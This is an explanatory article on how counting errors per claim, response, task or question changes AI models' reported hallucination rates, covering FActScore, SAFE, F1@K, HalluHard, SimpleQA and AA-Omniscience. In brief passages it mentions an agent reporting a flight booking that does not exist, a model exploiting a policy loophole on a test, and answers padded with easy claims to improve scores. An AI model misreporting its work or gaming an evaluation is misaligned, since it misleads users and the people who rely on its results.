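# How the choice of error unit changes conclusions about model reliability

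## What an error rate counts

The error rate of an AI model is the number of failures divided by the number of things that could have failed. In engineering, the denominator is often time. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a 2026 comment on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, quotes the agency's definition of reliability as the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, over a given period. A language model has no obvious measure of operating time, so testers variously count statements, questions, whole answers, finished jobs or attempted attacks. The error unit is the thing they judge right or wrong and count in the denominator. Changing the unit can multiply the error rate by twenty-five or more with no change in the model's behavior.

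If an assistant writes 1,000 memos of 25 claims each, and 250 of the 25,000 claims are false, its claim error rate is 1%. The share of memos with an error depends on how the false claims are distributed. If each falls in a different memo, 250 memos contain an error, or 25%. If they fill ten memos completely, those ten are worthless, but only 1% of memos contain an error.

If the memos are grouped into 100 case files of ten, 250 faulty memos can affect anywhere from 25 files to all 100, depending on how many share a file. Ten faulty memos can affect between one and ten files. A claim error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with as few as 1% of files containing a false claim, or as many as 100%.

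Finally, suppose someone makes one decision based on each memo, and 30 memos lead to a wrong decision. That is 3% of decisions, a rate that can't be calculated from the 1% alone. If 250 memos contain one false claim each, readers must have caught most of the false claims or not needed them. If the false claims fill ten memos, at least 20 of the 30 wrong decisions have some other cause, such as a fact the memo left out.

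The example uses the four main units. A claim is one checkable statement within a longer answer. The boundaries between claims are partly a convention. For *MUCH*, a collection of labeled model answers, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) split 4,873 short answers into 20,751 claims, using a program that started a new claim at common function words and punctuation marks. A response is a model's complete answer to one prompt, so each memo is a response. A task is a whole job for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), and evaluators judge it by its final outcome. If the job is to prepare a complete case file, and a single false claim spoils it, the case file is the task. A decision is a point at which a model's output causes a person, or the model itself, to act or hold back.

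### What is judged, what is sampled, what is at stake

Arguments about error rates often run together three choices: what the evaluator judges, what the evaluator samples, and what the user stands to lose.

A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this case to distinguish the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome. An evaluator who grades only the transcript may pass an agent that a database check would fail. Conversely, an agent that gets several tool calls wrong but still ends with a valid reservation has a high error rate per step and a zero error rate per task.

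A firm auditing the memo-writing assistant would sample whole memos and check every claim in each, rather than sample claims individually. This affects the precision of the 1% estimate. Survey statisticians correct for it with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1). Here n̄ is the average number of judgments per sampled group and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same group. When the false claims fill ten memos, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 25, so the 25,000 claims provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones would. The 95% margin around the 1% widens from about 0.1 percentage points to about 0.6.

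Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated a standard error of 1.34 for model scores on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Without adjusting for the shared passages, it was 0.44. Whether a score needs a margin of error depends on what the sample represents. NIST distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. If the 1,000 memos are all the memos there will ever be, and the audit covers every one, the error rate is 1% with no margin. A margin is needed when that rate is used to predict errors in next year's memos.

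Two users of the same system can stand to lose different things from its mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may care most about strong candidates the tool overlooks, another about weak candidates it lets through, and a single count of mistakes serves neither firm well. An error count can even include cases where the user lost nothing. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as the test defined it, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

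### From claims to responses

How far apart can the claim error rate and the response error rate be? For responses of equal length the answer takes only a little algebra. Let there be M responses with n claims each. Write p for the share of claims that are false and r for the share of responses with at least one false claim. There are then pnM false claims and rM faulty responses. Every faulty response contains at least one false claim, so rM cannot exceed pnM, which means that r is at most np. No faulty response has room for more than n false claims, so pnM cannot exceed n × rM, which means that r is at least p. And r, being a share, cannot exceed 1. Together:

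p ≤ r ≤ min(1, np)

For the memos, this gives a range of 1% to 25%, matching the two arrangements described above. For the case files, which have 250 claims each, it gives 1% to 100%. If a reader knows only that 25% of 25-claim responses contain an error, the same bounds put the claim error rate between 1% and 25%.

If a faulty response contains k false claims on average, then r = np/k exactly, because rM faulty responses with an average of k false claims each contain pnM false claims in total. k directly measures clustering, the tendency of errors to fall together in the same response, task or scenario. It ranges from 1, when no two errors share a response, to n. Models differ in k. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of questions about a set of documents, ChatGPT and Gemini each gave a faulty response 40% of the time, but the faulty responses averaged 1.5 hallucinations (unsupported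 statements) for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini. The test included only 15 responses from ChatGPT and 10 from Gemini, so these figures illustrate the difference more than they measure it.

Without k, people usually fall back on independence. If every claim has the same probability p of being false, and the falsity of one claim carries no information about the others, all n claims are true with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of responses with an error is then

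r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the memos that is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%. For the case files it is 92%.

Both assumptions are doubtful for text, and when they fail, the formula tends to overstate the share of memos that contain an error. Claims in one memo depend on each other, so a wrong date at the top can produce a wrong interval, deadline and recommendation further down. Memos also differ in difficulty. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of claims wrong in the one memo in ten that covers an obscure subject, and none wrong in the others. The claim error rate is still 1%, and errors within the hard memos can still be independent of each other, but only about 9% of memos now contain one, less than half the 22% the formula gives. For the share to exceed 22%, some mechanism would have to spread errors across memos more evenly than chance does. So for a known p, the formula is probably better read as a high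 estimate than as a central one.

Speech recognition and statistics both measure errors in small and large units. Speech recognition has long reported a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the words in a reference transcript) beside a sentence error rate, the share of sentences with at least one such error. In ISIP's *The NIST Scoring Report*, a recognizer of spoken digits made 263 errors against 41,220 words, or 0.6%, and had errors in 241 of 12,547 sentences, or 1.9%. The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke had a recognizer pick the most likely word at each position instead of the most likely whole sentence. On telephone conversations, word errors fell from 38.5% to 37.3% while sentence errors rose from 65.3% to 65.8%. In statistics, the small unit is a significance test, with its per-comparison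 error rate, and the large one is a family of tests, whose family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm. *Experimentwise Error Rate* works through the case of five independent tests at the 5% level, which have a family-wise rate of 22.6%, below the upper limit of 25%. For the 66 possible comparisons among 12 group means, LibreTexts' *Pairwise Comparisons* puts the rate at about 70%. The formula for independent tests would give 97%, but comparisons that share a mean tend to produce false alarms together. Choosing the family means choosing the error unit, and John Tukey, whose 1953 monograph shaped the subject, insisted that everything depends on making that choice sensibly, according to Benjamini and Braun (2002) in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*.

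### Two ways to take an average

Real memos vary in length, so "the average error rate" can mean two things. A pooled rate is the number of false claims in all the memos divided by the total number of claims. A per-response average is the mean of each memo's share of false claims, so a memo of five claims counts as much as a memo of 45.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 memos have five claims each and half have 45. The total is still 25,000 claims, 250 of them false, for a pooled rate of 1%. The per-response average is 0.56% if all the false claims are in the long memos and 5% if they are all in the short ones. The bounds from the last section also no longer hold. Six long memos could contain all 250 false claims, so the share of faulty memos can be as low as 0.6%, which is below the claim error rate.

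Speech researchers report both kinds of average. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide on scoring broadcast transcripts, lists the word error rate for the whole collection next to the mean of the rates for each story. In ISIP's digit report, the pooled rate and the mean over speakers are both 0.6%, as expected when every speaker read almost the same number of words.

Per-response error rates vary more when responses are short, because one error in a two-claim answer is a rate of 50%. But if every claim has the same chance of being wrong, two-claim and fifty-claim answers have the same average share of errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) attributes a hallucination rate of 33.1% of claims on one question set to answers of only two or three claims, in which a small mismatch of units or dates weighs heavily. This explanation works only if a short answer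 contains about as many mismatches as a long one. That may well be true of answers that consist of little more than a figure and its unit, but it depends on the questions and would have to be checked.

The way a test set is built can also affect the length of the answers in it. Dentan and colleagues had two models label every claim and discarded any answer where the two disagreed on at least one claim. Long answers offer more chances to disagree. Going by their counts, the average answer had about 5.3 claims before this filter and 4.3 after it, so a response error rate computed from the remaining answers is based on shorter answers, on average, than those in the original set.

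### How bad an error has to be

Every error count also has a severity threshold, which is how serious an error must be before the evaluator counts it. A misspelled street name and a wrong drug dose are both false claims, but the wrong dose is usually more serious.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina et al., 2026), a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates come from different tasks and measurement methods and have no common denominator. The paper also cites a finding that 44% of hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. Its panel of 11 specialists required both a count of hallucinations and an assessment of their clinical impact.

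As an illustration, if that 44% applied to the memos, 110 of the 250 false claims would be serious, and the claim error rate would drop from 1% to 0.44%. The change in the response error rate again depends on clustering. If each faulty memo has one false claim, the share of faulty memos drops from 25% to 11%. If the false claims fill ten memos, with 11 serious ones in each, the share stays at 1%. So two evaluators who agree on every claim, and differ only on which errors to count, can report a large improvement for one assistant and none for another with the same claim error rate.

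An average severity cannot replace a threshold, because a low average can include a few dangerous errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits using models that are now old, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. It also found that the summaries omitted clinically relevant information. No threshold on claims can catch these omissions, because a fact missing from a summary is not one of its claims.

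## Errors per claim

Before anyone can divide false claims by all claims, someone has to turn running text into a list of claims and decide which of them are wrong. Language models now do most of that work. Suppose a model, asked about an old factory, writes this about an invented mill:

Harlow Mill opened in 1874 as a cotton mill and employed 300 people at its peak. It closed in 1931 because of a fire.

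Suppose also that the mill really opened in 1884, and that everything else in the first two sentences is true.

A model first splits the text into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, so "it closed in 1931" becomes "Harlow Mill closed in 1931". The evaluator then drops anything that nobody could check, here the opinion in the last sentence. A program searches for evidence on each remaining claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web, and a model reads the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Finally, the evaluator calculates the share of unsupported claims, either across all answers together or separately for each answer.

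The number of claims in the denominator depends partly on the splitter. One splitter might treat each factual sentence as a claim. Another might list five facts about Harlow Mill: it made cotton, it opened in 1874, it employed 300 people at its peak, it closed in 1931, and a fire caused the closure. A third might add redundant claims, such as that Harlow Mill was a mill, that it employed people and that it closed.

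| How the splitter works | Claims | Unsupported | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per factual sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| One claim per fact | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| One claim per fact, plus three restatements | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| One claim per fact, with the opinion left in | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Every row uses the same text with the same single mistake. A finer split doesn't always give a lower error rate. If the product, the opening date and the workforce were all wrong, the error rate would still be 50% when splitting by sentence, but 60% when splitting by fact.

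The number of errors depends on what evaluators check the claims against. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Evaluators most often compared the output with the text the model had received. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in 11 the standard was unclear. If a summary repeats a mistake from its source, the mistake counts as an error only when evaluators check it against outside knowledge.

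### FActScore and its successors

In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits model-written biographies into "atomic facts" and checks them against Wikipedia. In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended this approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of model-generated questions that call for long answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which drops claims irrelevant to the question and checks each remaining claim with a series of Google searches. Later that year, Song and colleagues introduced VeriScore, which extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute and uses neighboring sentences as context when splitting each sentence into claims.

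In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined one answer of 19 sentences that SAFE had split into 57 claims, and counted 39 problems. SAFE had extracted "The implications are significant", which nobody can check, from a sentence about the significance of a distinction in philosophy. It had also listed "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and the same statement with "logic" in place of "reason" as two claims, then extracted near-copies of both from a later sentence. One answer is weak evidence for a failure rate, but it shows that a single idea can be counted four times in the denominator.

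The FaStfact pipeline gives the splitter many sentences at once so that it can detect repetition. The splitter also labels each claim from memory. If the model assigns its label a high enough probability, the pipeline accepts the label without a search. For the other claims, it retrieves whole web pages averaging about 7,000 words, whereas earlier pipelines mostly relied on search-result snippets of about 24 words.

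To compare pipelines, Wan and colleagues put 20 questions from each of five existing sets to four models and collected 400 answers, averaging 31 sentences each. Ten annotators corrected the claim lists and the labels, leaving about 17 claims per answer. The pipelines scored the same answers, using the same underlying model, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of supported claims with a term for the number of claims. The answers scored 0.79 based on the annotators' labels, 0.78 with FaStfact, 0.90 with VeriScore, 0.96 with SAFE and 0.99 with FacTool, another pipeline. SAFE's claim count differed from the annotators' 17 or so by an average of 14 per answer.

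FaStfact's lead is less impressive than it looks because the annotators made the "true" claim lists by correcting FaStfact's own output. Editors tend to leave most of a list unchanged, so these lists probably resemble FaStfact's more than lists written from scratch would. The spread among the other pipelines is better evidence that two research groups could score identical answers and publish noticeably different figures because they chose different software.

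The same annotations also show how broad the label "unsupported" is. One claim was that the smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained only scattered growth figures, and it labeled the claim as having not enough evidence. The full web pages gave yearly sales, which work out to average growth of about 37%, and FaStfact marked the claim as refuted. Both labels count as errors, so the disagreement doesn't change the error rate. But across the whole benchmark, the annotators marked 18.5% of claims as unsupported and only 8.1% as refuted, and had too little evidence to decide on another 9.0%. An evaluator who counted only refuted claims would report less than half the error rate, with the same answers and the same splitter.

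### Why count claims at all

Counting errors per claim has two advantages over marking whole answers right or wrong, although whole-answer marking may seem simpler because a per-claim error rate depends on so many choices.

One use of a claim error rate is to compare an assistant that writes ten claims per answer with one that writes forty. A response error rate tends to rise with length, as the memos and case files showed, but a claim error rate doesn't rise merely because an answer contains more claims. (Quality may still fall with length for other reasons, and some researchers have found that it does.) The comparison requires a splitter that treats both assistants alike. Wan and colleagues had a model look for claims that VeriScore had missed. The missed claims amounted to 9.5% of the number extracted from DeepSeek-R1's answers and 18.7% of the number extracted from GPT-4o's. If missed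 claims are wrong more or less often than the rest, the two models' error rates are off by different amounts.

Claim-level results also have the advantage of showing where the errors are. A lawyer who knows which claims are doubtful can check those first, whereas one who knows only that a quarter of memos contain an error has to recheck every memo in full.

A checker can flag doubtful claims even without outside evidence. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared methods that ask a model the same question several times and look for consistency. In the simplest version, the checker splits the original answer into claims and estimates, for each claim s and each of m further answers y₁ to yₘ, the probability that the further answer implies the claim. The claim's confidence score is the average:

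c(s) = (1/m) × [P(y₁ implies s) + … + P(yₘ implies s)]

A date scores near 1 if it appears in every answer and near 0 if it appears only once. The study tested this simple score on several models and datasets, including a new set of 400 questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. It did as well as more complex scores or better. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, probably because a sentence often contains several claims and a single score doesn't show which of them is in doubt. However, the method misses mistakes that a model makes every time, because the model then looks confident and consistent.

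Bouchard and colleagues treat scoring claims and combining those scores into one figure for the response as separate design choices. An answer with ten claims at 0.9 confidence has the same average as an answer with nine claims at 1.0 and one at 0, but only the second contains a claim that someone should obviously check or delete. In their experiments, deleting low-confidence claims and rebuilding the answer from the rest was highly effective at improving factuality. It can also remove true claims about which the model was inconsistent, so an answer with a lower claim error rate may be less complete.

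### HalluHard: claims in conversation

Recent models have little room to improve on LongFact. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a claim error rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family without web search. The paper's own benchmark is much harder, with 950 opening questions on law, published research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

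In law, research and medicine, the error unit is the claim. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled five claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and subject. An automated judge reads the cited source in full where it can, including PDFs, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, the error unit is the response, so one invented package, import or function call makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

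On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5 with thinking enabled, again without web search, hallucinated in 87.3% of its claims. This is far higher than the 1% on LongFact, although both rates are per claim. LongFact's topics are well documented online, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. HalluHard also counts a true statement as an error if the cited source doesn't contain it. To compare per-claim rates, a reader therefore also needs to know what the claims were about and what counted as an error.

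Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations, at 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search at 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. Each average is the unweighted mean of three claim rates and one response rate, so it is not a share of either claims or responses and can't be converted into one. On the three subjects scored by claim, Opus averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 averages 45.7%. The order reverses on programming, which is scored by response, where 29.0% of Opus's answers and 15.8% of GPT-5.2's contained a hallucination. The subject changes along with the unit, so the reversal can't be attributed to the unit alone.

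The separate claim labels show differences that an average or a single score per answer would hide. On research questions with web search, the two models cited wrong references at nearly the same rate, 7.0% of claims for Opus and 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that Claude cites more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models can't open. Some of the gap may therefore come from file formats.

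If 1,500 claims were independent, the 95% margin of error around a rate of 30% would be about 2.3 percentage points. They are not independent, because up to 15 of them come from the same conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again later. If all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the margin would be 9 points. The true margin is between these two figures. Opus's small advantage on legal questions (33.0% against 35.6%) could easily be due to chance, but its 23-point advantage on research questions is very unlikely to be.

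The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE agreed with them 81.8% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

### Padding, and what F1@K does about it

If 4 of an answer's 20 claims are false, its claim error rate is 20%. Adding 20 easy true claims lowers the rate to 10%, but the answer still contains the same 4 false claims, and the reader has twice as many claims to read. In general, if f of n claims are false, adding m true claims lowers the rate from f/n to f/(n + m), which approaches zero as m grows.

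A model can also lower its rate by saying very little, since an answer with one safe claim has no errors. Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K along with SAFE to deal with this. Write S for the number of supported claims in an answer and N for the number of unsupported ones. Precision is S/(S + N), which is 1 minus the claim error rate. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

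F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set to 20, three invented answers score as follows.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Claim error rate | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary, padded with 20 easy claims | 36 | 4 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The very short answer has the best error rate and the worst F1, as intended. However, padding still raises the score, because recall stops growing after 20 true claims but precision keeps rising with every easy claim after that. Wan and colleagues call this the "verbosity blindspot". SAFE's relevance check removes off-topic padding, but not easy facts about the subject.

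The choice of K can also decide which of two models scores higher. An answer with 10 true claims and no false ones beats an answer with 30 true claims and 10 false ones by 1.00 to 0.86 if K is 10, but loses by 0.40 to 0.75 if K is 40. According to Wan and colleagues, evaluators commonly set K to the median or maximum number of claims that their own pipeline extracts from a sample of answers. A splitter that produces many near-duplicates therefore raises K, which makes a high score harder to reach for every model, especially those that write briefly.

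Their alternative, F1@K′, replaces the fixed K with K′, the number of claims that annotators find in that answer. Recall becomes 2/(1 + e^(γ|S − K′|)), where γ is a scaling constant, so the score falls whenever S differs from K′. Wan and colleagues present this as a fix for the blindspot. It penalizes a pipeline that counts the same fact twice, but doesn't seem to penalize a padded answer. Twenty distinct, true additions raise both S and K′ by 20, so the difference stays the same and precision goes up as before.

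F1@K′ can still rank models differently from the claim error rate. On Wan and colleagues' leaderboard, whose models are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranks first with an F1@K′ of 0.803 and GPT-4o ranks second with 0.786. But on average, 12.1% of Gemini's claims were unsupported, compared with 9.2% of GPT-4o's.

Fan and colleagues instead rely on a fixed sample of five claims per answer to keep models from gaining by making fewer or less informative claims. Sampling gives every answer about the same weight, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad answers or make only cautious claims, because a random sample has, on average, the same proportion of padding as the full answer, and claims sampled from a cautious answer are just as cautious.

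Evaluators can better guard against padding by listing the required facts before they see any answer. Information-retrieval researchers call these facts nuggets. Padding an answer with true facts that are not on the list doesn't increase recall. If an answer covers half the list and 80% of its claims are true, its F1 is 0.62, and no amount of such padding can raise it above 0.67. However, someone has to decide which facts belong on the list for each question.

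### Claims that matter more than others

Padding works because an average gives every claim the same weight, which can also hide an error in the one claim the user asked for. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, built the VITALERRORS benchmark to measure this. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions from six datasets, each in a paragraph, and then make two altered copies of every answer. One copy omits the most important piece of information and the other falsifies it, with as few other changes as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer changes Apache to Sioux but leaves the rest of the paragraph intact, including a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache.

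They then scored all three versions with FActScore, which counts every claim, and with a measure that counts only the claims GPT-4o had labeled vital to the question. The table gives the percentage of claims that the reference documents supported.

| Questions and claims counted | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
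| One right answer, vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Open-ended, all claims | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended, vital claims | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |

FActScore does not change when the key fact is missing, because it scores only the claims an answer makes. When the key fact is wrong, the score drops by only six points on questions with one right answer, even though the answer is now useless.

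These answers contain about 22 claims on average, so a six-point drop is about what between one and two false claims would produce. The vital-claims score falls by 24 points, but each answer has fewer than five vital claims on average, so that drop also corresponds to about one false claim. Most of the vital-claims score's extra sensitivity comes from dividing the same error by a smaller number of claims. In effect, Wanner and colleagues have changed the error unit from the claim to the vital claim.

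In the unaltered answers to questions with one right answer, 27% of vital claims lacked support, compared with 17% of all claims. The ordinary claim error rate therefore understated how often these answers lacked support on the point the user had asked about.

Wanner and colleagues use nuggets to detect omissions. On questions with one right answer, removing the key fact lowered the share of all nuggets covered from 27.7% to 19.1%, and the share of vital nuggets from 52.4% to 27.5%. They also tried flagging any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. This flagged 90% of the falsified answers to these questions, but also 45% of the unaltered ones. Some of the flags on unaltered answers were presumably correct, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes when it isn't instructed to. Still, a method that flags nearly half of ordinary answers is of limited use for deciding which ones to withhold.

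Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both selected which fact to falsify and labeled which claims were vital, so part of the measure's success may just reflect the model's consistency in judging what matters. A test in which people choose the key facts would be more convincing.

Weighting also helps much less when a question has no single answer. On open-ended questions, the vital-claims score fell by seven points when the key fact was wrong, compared with five for FActScore. GPT-4o labeled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, so one error still has little effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues observe that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more in a biography than their occupation. They tried weights that decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but this assumes that each claim matters strictly more than the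 next, which they consider usually false. They leave open where the weights should come from, and the answer may differ by user and topic.

A claim's importance to the question also differs from the severity of an error in it. If someone asks what a drug treats and the answer adds a wrong maximum dose, the dose is peripheral to the question but could easily be the most dangerous claim in the text. A score that counts only vital claims would leave it out.

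## Errors per question, and which questions count

A short-answer test avoids most of the difficulties of counting errors by claim. Each question asks for one fact, so the error unit is the question, and evaluators don't have to split the answer or decide which part of it matters. But a model can decline to answer or say it doesn't know. Publishers treat these abstentions differently, so "hallucination rate" can mean different things even on the same test.

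Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its error rate is 20% of all questions, 29% of the 70 questions it attempted, or 40% of the 50 it didn't answer correctly. Call those 50 questions misses, whether the model gave a wrong answer or none. Write C for the share of questions answered correctly, W for the share answered wrongly and A for the share of abstentions, so that C + W + A = 1. Then:

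wrong per question = W

wrong per attempt = W / (C + W)

wrong per miss = W / (W + A) = W / (1 − C)

The rate per question is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The rate per attempt is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The rate per miss is the chance that the model gives a false answer rather than abstaining, when it doesn't give the right one. If a model answers correctly more often than it abstains, the rate per miss is the highest of the three.

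Anyone who knows a model's accuracy (C) and one of these rates can usually calculate the other two. Without C, a given rate per miss is consistent with any rate per question from close to zero up to the same figure.

### SimpleQA: one table, three rankings

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for seven models, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The card reports both right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate everything else in this table. The models are now old, and OpenAI wrote a month after the card that some models were already close to 100% on the test.

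| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 7% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4% | 52% | 54% | 93% |

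The ranking of gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini depends on the error unit. The small model has a lower error rate per question (26% against 40%) and per miss (33% against 89%), but a higher one per attempt (54% against 42%). It abstained on about half the questions, which kept its wrong answers down, but more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. The large model answered many more questions correctly and rarely abstained, so it gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions it didn't get right.

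GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking-mini have the same error rate per attempt, 54%. But GPT-4o attempted twice as many questions, so it gave twice as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones. The two models look the same to a user deciding how far to trust a given answer, but very different to one worried about the total number of false answers.

The 100% for o3 means only that o3 abstained on almost no questions. A model that got 99% of questions right and guessed wrongly on the last 1% would also have a rate of 100% per miss.

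In this table, OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the rate per question. The system card doesn't specify this, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists the same 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini as error rates, which add up to 100% with each model's accuracy and abstention rates. Earlier in the same section, the card uses "hallucination rate" for the percentage of factual claims in longer answers that contain an error, so the denominator there is the number of claims.

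### AA-Omniscience: wrong answers per miss

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the term for the rate per miss. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recall facts correctly and abstain when they can't. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer without tools. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

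Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Partial answers therefore enlarge the denominator but don't count as hallucinations. The firm also publishes a Net Score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which ranges from −100 to 100.

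The Net Score is useful when an announcement leaves out the accuracy. If s is the Net Score as a fraction and h is the hallucination rate, then s = C − h(1 − C), and so

C = (s + h) / (1 + h)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a Net Score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so its accuracy is 0.98/1.5, or about 65%. The article puts Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at 58%, ten points above Gemini 4 Argon's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and ranks its accuracy second, behind Claude Fable 5.2's. Astra's accuracy is therefore above Opus 5.5's 65%, which sets an upper limit on Astra's other two rates.

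The table shows results from October and November 2026. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong per miss (published) | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | over 65% | 59% | under 21% | under 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
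| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The last column leaves out partial answers. If they count as attempts, the rates per attempt are somewhat lower.

Opus's error rate is about four and a half times Carbon's per miss and about three times Carbon's per attempt. On 100 questions, Opus gives about seven more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. If abstaining does no harm, Opus is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

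It is uncertain whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Opus 5.5 gives fewer wrong answers per question. Astra does if its accuracy is above about 71%, even though its hallucination rate is higher.

A more basic problem with comparing rates per miss is that each model has its own denominator. Opus's 50% is a share of the roughly 1,040 questions it missed, and Carbon's 11% is a share of the roughly 1,260 it missed. The two sets differ, and a model that answers more questions correctly has probably missed a harder set. Rates per attempt have a similar problem because each model selects which questions to attempt. Only the rate per question compares all models on the same questions.

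Learning can also worsen a model's rate per miss. Suppose the model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions learns the answers to 25 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 75 right answers, the same 20 wrong ones and five abstentions. Its rate per miss has doubled from 40% (20 of 50) to 80% (20 of 25), although the model is more useful than before.

The choice of questions also affects the error rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate on the benchmark's original 6,000 questions, so it answered about 8% of all questions wrongly. On the new set, Argon had 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, so it answered 2% of all questions wrongly. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

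For the new version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, added others, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. It warns against comparing scores across versions. The corrections may explain part of Argon's drop. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked as hallucinating, and these cases would make up a larger share of the errors if the model makes few. This is a guess, and the other changes to the question set could also have contributed.

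### How to misread 86%

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* reported that GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" effort setting, had the highest accuracy on the original question set, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% cannot be the share of all GPT-5.5's answers that were false, because right and wrong answers would then add up to 143%.

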